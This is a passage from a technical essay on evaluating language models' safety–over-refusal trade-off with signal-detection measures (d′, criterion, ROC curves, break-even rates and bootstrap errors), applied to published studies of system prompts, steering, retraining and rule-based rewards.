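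Some systems make two separate decisions, and varying the settings for one does not change the other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for example, runs behind a separate classifier. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of OR-Bench's hard prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent. If the classifier looks only at the request, changing the system prompt could not raise the answer rate on these prompts above 82.6 per cent. A curve traced by varying the system prompt would stop there, although changing the classifier's threshold could raise the rate further.

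### Changing the system prompt

System prompts are the easiest control to use because they require neither a score nor retraining. Gupta and Tanwisuth, whose results on instruction clarity appeared in the first section, also varied what the instructions asked for. They wrote eight families of prompts, each telling the model to prioritize one thing: answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following higher-ranking instructions, treating quoted text as untrusted, offering safe help, or processing a text without obeying it. Each family had three levels of clarity with three wordings per level, for a total of 72 system prompts. They also included a run without a system prompt.

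The ten open models received the same 850 requests under each prompt: 600 harmful ones (400 from HarmBench and 200 from XSTest) and 250 safe ones from XSTest. The researchers calculated *d′* and *c* for every combination of model, family and clarity level. They then measured each factor's effect using *partial η²*, the share of variance the factor explains after excluding variance due to the other factors. They repeated the analysis on two smaller sets of data to check whether the unequal test sizes had distorted it.

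| Partial η² | All 13 models: *d′* | All 13 models: *c* | Ten open models: *d′* | Ten open models: *c* | 28 shared requests: *d′* | 28 shared requests: *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 | 0.063 | 0.360 | 0.060 | 0.215 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 | 0.002 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0.098 |

Prompt family explained far more of the variance in the criterion (*c*) than in discriminability (*d′*) in all three analyses. The criterion averaged 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and it was higher with the latter for all 13 models. The effect on *d′* was smaller but statistically significant. *d′* averaged 2.46 with prompts that put answering first, 2.25 with prompts about evidence, and 2.28 with prompts about clarification. Differences between models were much larger than either effect, with a partial η² above 0.9 for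 both *d′* and *c*.

The raw differences are closer than they look in the table. A rise of 0.25 in *c* moves both *z*(*s*) and *z*(*h*) by 0.25, in opposite directions. A rise of 0.21 in *d′*, the largest gap between families that Gupta and Tanwisuth mention, moves each by only about 0.1. By this measure, changing the family moved the models about 2.4 times as far along their curves as across them, so system prompts are a fair but imperfect control.

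They also cover only a short stretch of the curve. For a model with a *d′* of 2.37, about average for the study, the change in the criterion from refusing first to answering first moves the operating point from roughly (81, 93) to (74, 96). To learn how the model behaves at a safety rate of 99 per cent, an evaluator would have to extrapolate or use a stronger control.

The grading is the weakest part of the study. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled each response without seeing the request. One human rater checked 105 responses from the three proprietary models and agreed with 69 per cent of the labels. Only flat refusals counted as refusals, so if a model responded to a harmful request by declining and suggesting something safer, or by asking a clarifying question, the response was scored as a miss. Clarifying questions made up about a third of responses across the study's three benchmarks.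 Instructions that encourage them can lower the measured *d′* even when the model gives no harmful help, which might explain part of the difference between families.

The results for the three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are based on too little data to support conclusions on their own. Only eight of the 28 requests given to all models were harmful, so under any one system prompt, a change in the response to one harmful request moved the hit rate by 12.5 points.

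Gupta and Tanwisuth drew an ROC curve for each model from its average *d′* over the prompt families, without sweeping a threshold. They assumed two normal distributions with equal variance, and this assumption determines the curve's shape. The measured points may or may not lie near the curve. Each model's criterion moved so little that the points cover too little of the range to trace a curve without the assumption.

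### Testing whether ability stays the same

If the true slope isn't 1, *d′* will change along a single curve, as it did for the invented classifier. Let *b* be the amount by which *z*(*s*) falls when *z*(*h*) rises by 1. A shift along the curve that changes the criterion by Δ*c* then changes *d′* by

Δ*d′* = [2(1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*)] × Δ*c*

Raising the criterion by 0.25 raises *d′* by about 0.06 if the slope is 0.8, and by about 0.17 if the slope is 0.5. The shape of the curves could therefore explain some of the change in *d′* that Gupta and Tanwisuth found. To tell whether the control did anything besides move the threshold, an evaluator needs a measure of ability that doesn't depend on the threshold.

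The area under the ROC curve, or *AUC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, *d′* equals √2 × *z*(AUC), so researchers often convert AUC to *d′*. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a control that adds the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged.

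Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this condition on a different decision. He asked six open models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a human or an AI. He scored each text by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers and calculated *d′* from the AUC. He then told the models, in a sentence added to the prompt, that either 20 or 80 per cent of the texts came from an AI. A higher share is a reason to answer "AI" more readily, but it doesn't indicate which texts came from an AI.

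Six models, two versions of each, three kinds of text and two orders of the answer options gave 72 comparisons. Raising the stated share moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of them. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so the criterion could hardly move. The criterion changed by 1.19 on average overall. *d′* changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in *d′* excluded zero in 28 comparisons, where chance would produce three or four. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough under every condition, the criterion always shifted reliably, while *d′* did so in only three.

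The sentence therefore mostly changed how cautious the models were, but it also changed how they ranked the texts, probably because it didn't shift all scores equally. The shift was nearly the same for every text in the base models, but it varied much more after further training.

An average change of 0.14 would matter little for a model with a *d′* of 3, but it mattered for Laubrock's models, which were often close to guessing. The further training he set out to study changed *d′* by only 0.34 on average. He therefore compared models only on identical prompts and averaged over both orders of the answer options. Because his figures come from judgments of authorship, they don't show how much *d′* varies with the prompt for refusals. But they are evidence that an evaluator should measure this variation before treating a small difference in *d′* as an improvement.

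A more direct way to change caution is *steering*, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it responds. Dong and colleagues steered five models toward calling an external tool, and the criterion moved in all of them. But for each model, they considered only steering strengths that kept *d′* within 25 per cent of its original value, then picked the one that lowered the criterion most. This selection limits how much *d′* can change, so the result is weak evidence that steering does not change ability.

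Dong and colleagues have better evidence for the models they trained to imitate steered copies. On five benchmarks they hadn't used to choose the steering strength, the AUC of all four models stayed within 0.02 of its starting value. Near an AUC of 0.75, a change of 0.02 is about 0.09 in *d′*. They found no significant change on their own benchmark, as mentioned in the first section, but that test may have been too small to detect one. They therefore ran an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out a change larger than a set size. It ruled out changes above 0.12 on their scale of discriminability for two of the models and was inconclusive for the other two.

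An apparent change in caution can also be a change in which word a model prefers. When Dong and colleagues reversed the question, so that "no" meant acting, most of the shift on their own benchmark reversed too. The training had mainly made the models readier to say "yes". An evaluator who uses yes/no questions should include both forms, because one form alone can't distinguish a preference for a word from a willingness to act.

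### Retraining and checkpoints

A developer can also change a model's caution by altering the mix of refusals and helpful answers in its training data. This usually moves the operating point further than a system prompt does, but each setting requires a new training run and produces a different model. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) did this with five models that can handle Arabic and tested the results on AraSafe, a set of 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. They measured safety as the share of harmful prompts that a model refused. This share is somewhat lower than the safety rate, because some responses that don't refuse are confused or harmless.

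Training on refusals alone pushed the models toward the corner where they refuse everything. Three of them refused more than 80 per cent of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two did so within 30. Adding helpful examples raised the answer rate again. ALLaM, a model built mainly for Arabic, went from (94.7, 71.9) with 30 per cent refusals in the mix to (92.4, 82.3) with 5 per cent. Its criterion rose from −0.52 to −0.25, and its *d′* from 2.20 to 2.36. Fanar, another Arabic model, went from (90.0, 86.0) with 20 per cent refusals to (79.0, 91.4) with 5 per cent. Its criterion also rose, but its *d′* fell from 2.36 to 2.17.

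A slope other than 1 could explain either change in *d′*, but the two models would need slopes on opposite sides of 1. It is at least as likely that the mix changed what the models learned. Zbib and colleagues note that they did not fully equalize the amount of training across mixtures, so the runs don't isolate the effect of the ratio. Both retrained versions of Fanar are better on both measures than the original, which operated at (74.7, 71.2). The training therefore did improve this model, and the mix then determined how cautious it was.

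Saved checkpoints take less compute to obtain, since a training run produces them anyway, but ability and caution can both change between them. With 30 per cent refusals in the mix, ALLaM refused 39.9 per cent of harmless prompts at checkpoint 50 and 19.5 per cent at checkpoint 200, while it continued to refuse more than 92 per cent of harmful ones. This may not be an improvement in ability. If the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 98 to 92 per cent, both checkpoints would lie on roughly the same curve of constant *d′*, because that fall is about as large on the *z* scale as the 20-point fall on harmless prompts.

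Zbib and colleagues also applied *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. The next table shows the operating points before and after this training, with *d′* and *c* calculated from them.

| Model | Before (*s*, *h*) | After (*s*, *h*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | (92.4, 81.4) | (89.5, 86.3) | 2.33 → 2.35 | −0.27 → −0.08 |
| Llama 8B | (92.8, 78.0) | (96.2, 68.7) | 2.23 → 2.26 | −0.34 → −0.64 |
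| ALLaM 7B | (92.3, 83.5) | (88.1, 83.7) | 2.40 → 2.16 | −0.23 → −0.10 |
| Qwen 3B | (92.8, 77.4) | (86.1, 82.1) | 2.21 → 2.00 | −0.36 → −0.08 |

The same method made Qwen 7B less cautious and Llama more cautious, with almost no change in *d′* for either. ALLaM and Qwen 3B became less cautious and also got worse at telling the prompts apart. The sampling error of each *d′* is about 0.05, so random variation in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the drops in *d′* for those two models, though each drop comes from a single training run.

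Finally, they tested each model with and without Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that does not officially support Arabic. Switching a classifier on and off gives only two points per model, too few to trace a curve. A classifier that only blocks requests can never lower a refusal rate. Yet with the guard, the retrained Qwen 7B refused fewer harmless prompts and fewer harmful ones, and the original Fanar's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 28.8 to 5.4 per cent. Adding the guard must also have changed how the models responded or how the grader judged their responses, so the two settings differ in more than caution.

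### Curves that belong to different things

A line through operating points can describe one model, one training method or a whole market. These three kinds of line are easy to confuse because they look alike on a graph. The single-model curve is the right one for judging whether a new version is a real improvement.

The curve of a training method connects models trained with different settings, such as Zbib and colleagues' mixtures, and shows what a developer could get by training again. Raising the target for refusing harmful prompts from 90 to 95 per cent meant refusing another 7.8 to 23.4 per cent of harmless ones, depending on the model, and no tested version of Fanar reached the higher target. If the chosen models had sat exactly on the targets, each extra point of safety would have lowered the answer rate on harmless prompts by 1.6 to 4.7 points. A different threshold or system prompt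 might achieve the same safety while refusing fewer or more harmless prompts.

The *frontier* across many models is the set of models that no other model dominates. These are the ones worth considering when choosing among existing models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models on four benchmarks, using a language model to label each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Only two models are on the frontier according to their published OR-Bench rates. Mistral 7B refused 0.04 per cent of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 13.8 per cent of harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 32B refused 0.17 per cent and gave no unsafe answers.

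Qwen is a different and larger model than Mistral, so its position on this frontier doesn't show what a more cautious Mistral would do. Reading the frontier as a trade-off curve would imply, without evidence, that Mistral's developers could remove every unsafe answer by lowering its answer rate by about an eighth of a percentage point. A frontier also tends to look slightly too good, because the models with the luckiest measurements are the most likely to be on it.

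### Why a scatter of models is not a curve

Every model can have a trade-off without any pattern appearing across models. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, and concluded that a model's refusal rate is essentially no guide to its vulnerability to harmful requests. But the OR-Bench study by Cui and colleagues, described in the first section, had found that models that rejected more toxic prompts nearly always rejected more safe ones too.

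Cui and colleagues correlated two refusal rates, so a trade-off appears as a positive correlation in their study, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas correlated two error rates, so it appears as a negative one in theirs. One study therefore found a strong trade-off across models and the other found none.

Both results are possible even if every model has an ordinary trade-off curve. In the simplest model, *z*(*s*) = ½*d′* − *c* and *z*(*h*) = ½*d′* + *c*. Across a group of models, the covariance of the two is

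Cov[*z*(*s*), *z*(*h*)] = ¼ Var(*d′*) − Var(*c*)

If the models differ mainly in caution, the covariance is negative and the scatter looks like a trade-off curve. If they differ mainly in ability, the covariance is positive, because the better models do well on both measures. It is zero when the standard deviation of *c* is half that of *d′*. When the standard deviation of *c* is 1.5 times that of *d′*, and ability and caution are unrelated, the correlation is −0.8. The correlation therefore depends on which models the researchers included, and it doesn't show what happens when one of them becomes more cautious.

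Four models from the audit show both effects. The rates are for OR-Bench, and *d′* and *c* follow from them.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 3.97 | −0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.33 | 1.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.36 | −0.27 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.43 | −0.48 |

Llama and DeepSeek differ mostly in caution and would produce a negative correlation on their own. Qwen and Airavata have fairly similar criteria but very different abilities. Qwen is better on both measures, so this pair moves the correlation in the positive direction. With rates so close to zero, the exact values of *d′* depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions, but the difference between Qwen and Airavata is too large for that to matter.

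The correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which is built for Indian languages. Across all 22 models in the OR-Bench rates that Al Hasan and Biswas published, the correlation is −0.02. Without Airavata, it is −0.38. The rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is −0.31 even with Airavata included. The audit's data therefore suggest a weak or moderate trade-off across models rather than independence, though the estimate is imprecise with so few models.

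The two studies also used different measures. Cui and colleagues counted how often a model rejected toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, so a model that corrected a harmful prompt's premise counted as safe without refusing. Models that often respond this way can have low rates of both unnecessary refusals and unsafe answers, which weakens the link between the two errors.

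Grading also adds noise. Al Hasan and Biswas had a second language model label all the responses. The two graders' rates correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. They disagreed mostly about partial help and answers with disclaimers. If both graders are equally reliable, noise of that size would shrink a true correlation of −0.9 to about −0.5, so it can explain only part of the gap. Counting both refusals and unsafe answers for the same group of models would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the definition of safety and how much from the choice of models.

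## Testing whether one model is better than another

Evaluators have several tests for whether one model is better than another or just more or less cautious. Testing for dominance requires the fewest assumptions but often gives no answer. The other tests usually give an answer, but each also requires a matched measurement, a judgment about values, an assumption about the shape of the trade-off curve, or the curve itself.

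The results in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) show where the tests disagree. The paper compares three ways of training a large model at OpenAI. The helpful-only model learned from people's ratings of how helpful a response was, and its training data contained no unsafe requests. The human-data model also learned from people's ratings of responses to safety-related prompts. For the rule-based model, the researchers replaced those safety ratings with a second language model that judged simple statements about each response, such as whether it contained an apology or criticized the user. The reward for a response was its helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of these judgments. OpenAI has since moved to safe completions, but the results include both measures, their standard errors and a second set of prompts.

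| Model | Safety rate | Answer rate | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 86.98 ± 1.6 | 97.84 ± 0.7 | 92.1 |
| Human-data | 99.04 ± 0.4 | 84.40 ± 1.8 | 91.1 |
| Rule-based | 93.95 ± 1.1 | 94.95 ± 1.0 | 94.4 |

Mu and colleagues use the name F1 for the harmonic mean of *s* and *h*, instead of precision and recall. The rule-based model has the highest F1. The test prompts were new, but the automatic grader relied on the same kind of judgments used to reward this model in training, which may have favored it. Members of the team also labeled responses to another set of prompts by hand, and the ranking was the same, with harmonic means of 97.1 for the rule-based model, 95.8 for helpful-only and 91.7 for human-data.

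### Dominance

None of the three models has both a higher safety rate and a higher answer rate than another on these prompts. The ranking by safety rate is the reverse of the ranking by answer rate, as it would be for one model at three levels of caution.

Mu and colleagues also tested the models on public prompts. They measured the safety rate on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the answer rate on 198 of XSTest's safe prompts.

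| Model | Safety rate, WildChat | Answer rate, XSTest | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 69.34 | 99.5 | 81.7 |
| Human-data | 99.82 | 95.5 | 97.6 |
| Rule-based | 96.03 | 99.5 | 97.7 |

On these prompts, the rule-based model dominates the helpful-only model, with the same answer rate and a safety rate 27 points higher. It is therefore better at any exchange rate that gives safety some value. The helpful-only model had the second-highest harmonic mean on the internal prompts, but here it has the lowest, by 16 points. The human-data model is almost level with the rule-based one.

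Strict dominance can depend on a single prompt. An answer rate of 99.5 per cent on 198 prompts means one refusal. When Mu and colleagues graded the same test with GPT-4, the helpful-only model had no refusals and the rule-based model had one, so the rule-based model no longer dominated. Few people would give up 27 points of safety to avoid one refusal. A more practical rule requires a clear gain on one measure and allows a loss on the other no larger than a margin fixed in advance.

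### Matching one measure

If neither model dominates, an evaluator can adjust how cautious one model is until both have the same safety rate, then compare their answer rates. This requires no assumption about the curve, as long as the safety rates match closely.

Two of Mu and colleagues' medium-sized models had nearly the same safety rate. One rule-based model, with large weights that the researchers set by hand, had a safety rate of 98.6% and an answer rate of 87.7%. The human-data model had a safety rate of 99.3% and an answer rate of 75.3%. The safety rates differ by about one standard error, while the answer rates differ by 12.4 points, nearly five standard errors. (The appendix table with these results seems to have its two column headings swapped in most rows, so the figures here follow the description in the text.)

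The 0.7-point gap in safety matters because the trade-off curve is nearly flat at such high safety rates, so a small change in safety goes with a large change in answer rate. If the evidence follows two normal distributions of equal width, the human-data model could give up those 0.7 points and raise its answer rate from 75.3 to about 82.7 per cent. More than half of the rules' large apparent advantage might therefore come from this gap, leaving about five points.

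The large models have different safety rates, but we can mix two of them to match the rule-based model's rate of 93.95 per cent. If a developer sent a random 58 per cent of requests to the human-data model and the rest to the helpful-only model, the mixture would have that safety rate and would answer 90.1 per cent of harmless prompts. The rule-based model answers 94.95 per cent, or 4.9 points more, with a standard error of about 2.1 points.

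The rule-based model is therefore probably better than any random mixture of the other two. That doesn't prove a real improvement, because any model whose trade-off curve bulges outward can beat such mixtures just by becoming more or less cautious. For example, versions A, B and C of the invented model all lie on one curve, yet B answers 85 per cent of harmless requests, while a half-and-half mixture of A and C with the same safety rate answers only 77.5 per cent.

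### Break-even exchange rates

The *break-even exchange rate* is the exchange rate at which two models are equally good. If model 1 has the higher answer rate and model 2 the higher safety rate, it is

break-even = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₂ − *s*₁)

Compared with the human-data model, the rule-based model gains 10.55 points of answer rate and loses 5.09 points of safety rate, so the break-even rate is 2.07 points of answers per point of safety. Someone who would give up more answers than that for a point of safety should prefer the human-data model. Compared with the helpful-only model, the rule-based model gains 6.97 points of safety and loses 2.89 points of answers, so the break-even rate is 0.41. The rule-based model is therefore the best of the three for anyone whose exchange rate is between 0.41 and 2.07. The harmonic mean ranks it first because the mean's exchange rate stays well within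 that range, from 0.73 at the human-data model's operating point to 1.27 at the helpful-only model's.

This way of reporting the comparison leaves the value judgment to the reader, and the results can be converted into numbers of requests. Suppose 1 in 100 requests is harmful and the test prompts resemble real ones. Out of 10,000 requests, the rule-based model would answer about 1,044 more harmless requests than the human-data model and give about 5 more unsafe responses. The reader can then decide whether one unsafe response is worse than about 205 unnecessary refusals. Real traffic contains mostly ordinary requests that either model would answer, so the actual number of extra answers would be smaller.

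Break-even rates have sampling errors. At an exchange rate of *E*, the rule-based model's advantage over the human-data model is 10.55 − 5.09*E* points. If the published errors are independent, the standard error of this advantage is √(4.24 + 1.37*E*²), and the advantage is statistically indistinguishable from zero for any *E* between about 1.1 and 4.1. The rule-based model's advantage over the helpful-only model is indistinguishable from zero for *E* between 0.07 and 1.1. The rule-based model therefore clearly leads both rivals only for readers whose exchange rate is close to 1.1.

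Which model is better can also depend on the choice of prompts. On the public prompts, the break-even rate between the rule-based and human-data models is only 1.06, so a reader who values one point of safety as much as 1.5 points of answers would prefer the rule-based model on one test and the human-data model on the other.

The definition of the safety rate can have an even larger effect. Mu and colleagues report the share of responses that contain no disallowed content, and they seem to have included responses to harmless prompts. In the hand-labeled results, the safety rates of 93.64, 97.27 and 100 per cent match 309, 321 and 330 safe responses out of 330. Only 70 prompts in that test called for a refusal, so most of the 330 responses must have been to harmless prompts, where unsafe content is presumably rare.

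If all the unsafe responses were to harmful prompts, the rule-based model's nine would come from at most 70 prompts, so its safety rate on harmful prompts would be at most 87 per cent, not 97. The break-even rate against the human-data model would fall from 4.5 to just under 1. The rule-based model's harmonic mean would fall from the published 97.1 to about 91.8, almost the same as the human-data model's, which would stay at about 91.7. If the internal safety rate also covers all 1,338 prompts in that test, the same correction would lower the break-even rate there from 2.1 to about 1.2.

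### Discriminability with equal and unequal spread

Discriminability (*d′*) removes the value judgment but requires a model of the evidence. It also requires a hit rate, which the share of responses without unsafe content only approximates. That share may include responses to harmless prompts, and a response to a harmful prompt can be safe without being a refusal. The values of *d′* below are therefore rough estimates.

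The standard error of *d′* comes from the *delta method*, which treats a curved function as straight over the short range of the error. The slope of *z* at a proportion *p* is 1/φ(*z*(*p*)), so

SE of *z*(*p*) ≈ SE of *p* / φ(*z*(*p*))

For the human-data model, the safety rate contributes an error of 0.004/0.0257, or 0.16, to *d′*, and the answer rate contributes 0.018/0.239, or 0.08. The safety rate contributes twice as much even though its own standard error is less than a quarter as large. The standard error of *d′* is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two contributions, or 0.17.

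On the internal prompts, *d′* is 3.15 ± 0.16 for the helpful-only model, 3.35 ± 0.17 for the human-data model and 3.19 ± 0.13 for the rule-based model. The human-data model has the highest estimated *d′* but the lowest harmonic mean. Its lead over the rule-based model is 0.16, less than the standard error of the difference (0.22), so the data can't show that it is really ahead. The criteria differ far more, at 0.45, −0.67 and 0.04 in the same order. The rule-based model has the best harmonic mean mainly because it is close to the balanced point.

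A difference of 0.16 in *d′* would be hard to interpret even with a much larger test. Laubrock found that reversing the order of two answer options changed *d′* by 0.16 on average, although his models were judging authorship, not deciding whether to refuse.

If the harmful and harmless evidence have different spreads, the curve's slope *b* on the *z* scales isn't 1 and *d′* changes along it, as the previous section showed. The unequal-variance form, *d*ₐ, corrects for this:

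*d*ₐ = √[2/(1 + *b*²)] × [*z*(*s*) + *b* × *z*(*h*)]

When the slope *b* is 1, *d*ₐ equals *d′*. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes both as measures of sensitivity for language models. Calculating *d*ₐ requires the slope, and estimating the slope takes at least two operating points per model. Mu and colleagues give only one for each large model, so we can only calculate *d*ₐ for several assumed slopes.

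| Slope *b* | Helpful-only | Human-data | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.03 | 3.48 | 3.16 |
| 1.0 | 3.15 | 3.35 | 3.19 |
| 1.2 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| 1.5 | 3.26 | 3.03 | 3.15 |

The rule-based model doesn't rank first at any slope. With a slope of 1.2, all three models are within 0.03 of one another, so the internal results are consistent with the training methods having only moved the models to different points on a single trade-off curve. The results are also consistent with three different curves. Most of the slopes that Swets collected from other fields were between 0.7 and 1.0, which would favor the human-data model, but even at 0.8 its lead over the rule-based model is only about 1.4 standard errors.

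On the public prompts, *d′* is 3.08 for the helpful-only model, 4.61 for the human-data model and 4.33 for the rule-based model. Both kinds of safety training raised discriminability on these prompts, but the gap between the two trained models is again smaller than its error.

The medium-sized models are informative because Mu and colleagues added the rule-based reward to three different reward models, which score responses during training.

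| Reward model | Without rules (*s*, *h*) | With rules (*s*, *h*) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | (84.9, 95.6) | (94.5, 93.7) | 2.74 → 3.13 |
| Outdated safety data | (96.8, 80.1) | (97.9, 90.8) | 2.70 → 3.36 |
| Human data | (99.3, 75.3) | (96.2, 91.7) | 3.14 → 3.16 |

The rules raised the harmonic mean in all three cases. With the outdated data, both measures improved, so we can call the new model better without relying on *d′*, though the gain in safety is within its error. With the helpful-only reward model, *d′* rose by about two standard errors, but the training examples and prompts changed along with the reward. With the human data, the answer rate rose by 16 points while *d′* stayed almost the same, as we would expect from a shift along the trade-off curve.

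### Sampling error and perfect scores

The standard errors above treat the two models' results as independent, but both models respond to the same prompts, so an evaluator who has the individual responses can estimate the difference more precisely. Suppose that model X answers 450 of 500 harmless prompts and model Y answers 465. If we treat the results as independent, the difference of 3 percentage points has a standard error of 1.8 points and isn't significant. But if Y answered 20 prompts that X refused, and X answered 5 that Y refused, the models disagree on only 25 prompts, and the standard error is 1.0 point, a third of the difference.

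A *paired bootstrap* applies this idea to any score. The evaluator draws a new sample of harmful prompts and a new sample of harmless ones, each with replacement and as large as the original, then recalculates *s*, *h*, *d′* and the break-even rate from both models' recorded responses to those prompts. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences between the models forms a confidence interval. The evaluator can also count how often one model beat the other on both measures. The two rates from each repetition should stay together, because the uncertainty in a break-even rate depends on both.

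When an evaluator samples several responses to each prompt, the bootstrap should resample prompts rather than individual responses. Mu and colleagues sampled five responses to each of the 790 WildChat prompts, and their standard errors match what 3,950 independent responses would give. If a model responds in much the same way each time, the sample effectively has only 790 independent observations, and the helpful-only model's standard error would be up to 1.6 points instead of 0.7.

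A bootstrap over prompts also doesn't measure how much the results would change if the developers retrained the models. Mu and colleagues averaged five checkpoints from near the end of training because results after reinforcement learning vary a lot. Checkpoints from the same run share most of their training history, so comparing training methods also requires separate runs.

Rates close to 100 per cent create a different problem. The next table shows how the error changes for a test with 500 prompts of one kind. The last column shows how much *z* would rise if the model had failed on one fewer prompt, using the log-linear correction described below.

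| Success rate | Failures | Standard error of the rate | Standard error of *z* | Effect of one prompt on *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 1.3 points | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 5 | 0.4 points | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 99.8% | 1 | 0.2 points | 0.32 | 0.34 |

As a rate approaches 100 per cent, its *z* value becomes less precise, even though the rate itself becomes more precise. Above 99 per cent, a few prompts can therefore decide which model has the higher *d′*. In the XSTest results, a second refusal by the rule-based model would have lowered its *d′* by 0.25, almost as much as the gap between its *d′* and that of the human-data model.

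At exactly 100 per cent, *z* is infinite. The remedy from the first section, adding 0.5 to the successes and 1 to the number of prompts, is called the *log-linear correction*. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses it to study how well models predict their own refusals. Evaluators should apply it to every rate in a comparison, because correcting only the perfect rates would adjust some models and not others.

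The correction makes *d′* finite, but the value of *d′* then depends on the size of the test. In the hand-labeled results, the human-data model had a safety rate of 100 per cent. If that represents 330 responses, the corrected *z*(*s*) is 2.97. The same perfect rate would give 2.46 on 70 prompts and 3.29 on 1,000. A small test therefore limits how high *d′* can go. With 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests, about as many as Gupta and Tanwisuth gave to their three proprietary models, a flawless model gets a corrected *d′* of only 3.57 if each request counts once. With the 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests they gave to the ten open models, it would get 6.02. An evaluator comparing models tested on sets of different sizes could mistake this limit for a difference in ability.

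Neither the bootstrap nor the usual formula gives a sensible standard error for a perfect score. Resampling 330 successes always yields 330 successes, and the published standard error is 0.0. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. That is 0.9 per cent for 330 responses and about 4 per cent for 70. When both models score near the maximum, harder prompts are more useful for telling them apart than a better formula.

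### Comparing whole curves

An evaluator who can trace both models' curves can compare them at more than one operating point. Sameni calls one classifier globally dominant if its curve is higher everywhere, and locally dominant if it is higher only over part of the range. A globally dominant model offers a better option at every level of caution. A developer can still lose this advantage by choosing a bad threshold, which is why Sameni warns that a dominant classifier need not have the higher accuracy or F-score. He also notes that it may do worse on particular subgroups. For example, a model with the higher curve overall might be worse on prompts about self-harm.

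When two models' curves cross, neither model is better overall. The first section described two possible curves for version C of the invented model, and they cross at (91, 91). At an answer rate of 64 per cent, the model with the narrower spread of evidence from harmful requests is safer. At an answer rate of 99 per cent, the wide-spread model is safer, with a safety rate of 71 per cent compared with 54 per cent for the narrow-spread model. A developer should therefore choose the narrow-spread model if it is cautious and the wide-spread model if it is permissive.

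The area under the ROC curve is 0.970 for both models, so it does not show the difference between them. The area averages the safety rate over every possible answer rate, including rates nobody would use. An evaluator can instead calculate the area over a range chosen in advance, such as safety rates above 95 per cent, or report the answer rate at two or three fixed safety rates.

*Hypervolume* is an alternative for a set of operating points. The evaluator chooses a reference point that is worse than all of them and measures the area between it and the points, counting every position that at least one point matches or beats on both measures. For a single model with reference point (*s*₀, *h*₀), the hypervolume is (*s* − *s*₀)(*h* − *h*₀), a rescaled product, so the choice of reference point sets the exchange rate. With a reference of (80, 80), the rule-based model scores 209, the helpful-only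 model 125 and the human-data model 84. With (86, 50), the human-data model comes first with 449, ahead of the rule-based model with 357 and the helpful-only model with 47. Hypervolume also never falls when the evaluator adds another setting, so a method tested at ten settings has an advantage over one tested at two.

Mu and colleagues traced part of a curve for their own method by varying the ratio of prompts that called for refusal to prompts that called for an answer during reinforcement learning. Changing this ratio moved the models along a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. They tested only medium-sized rule-based models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human-data model could reach the same combinations of the two.

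The human-data model's caution was probably adjustable. Its first version refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the ratings, where only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that people had rated poorly. After they added a bad refusal to the examples for every harmless prompt, the retrained model answered most harmless prompts. They don't report what a further adjustment would have done.

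The missing experiment is the same sweep with human data. It would train several large human-data models on different mixes, or with different numbers of poorly rated refusals, and test them on the same prompts with the same grader. The main comparison would be the answer rate at a safety rate of about 94 per cent, where the rule-based model's answer rate is 94.95 per cent. If the human-data model's curve has a slope of 1, its answer rate there would be about 96.4 per cent, higher than the rule-based model's. With a slope of 1.5, it would be about 93.8 per cent, which is lower. The two methods tie at a slope of about 1.26.

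### Recent claims to have moved the frontier

Later papers often claim a better trade-off between safety and refusal, but they differ in how much of the curve they measured. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to reason about a request before responding. They compared this method, TARS, with three others: reinforcement learning without reasoning, imitation of a larger model's reasoning, and preference training. To trace the curve for each method, they trained five models, with harmful prompts making up 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the training mix.

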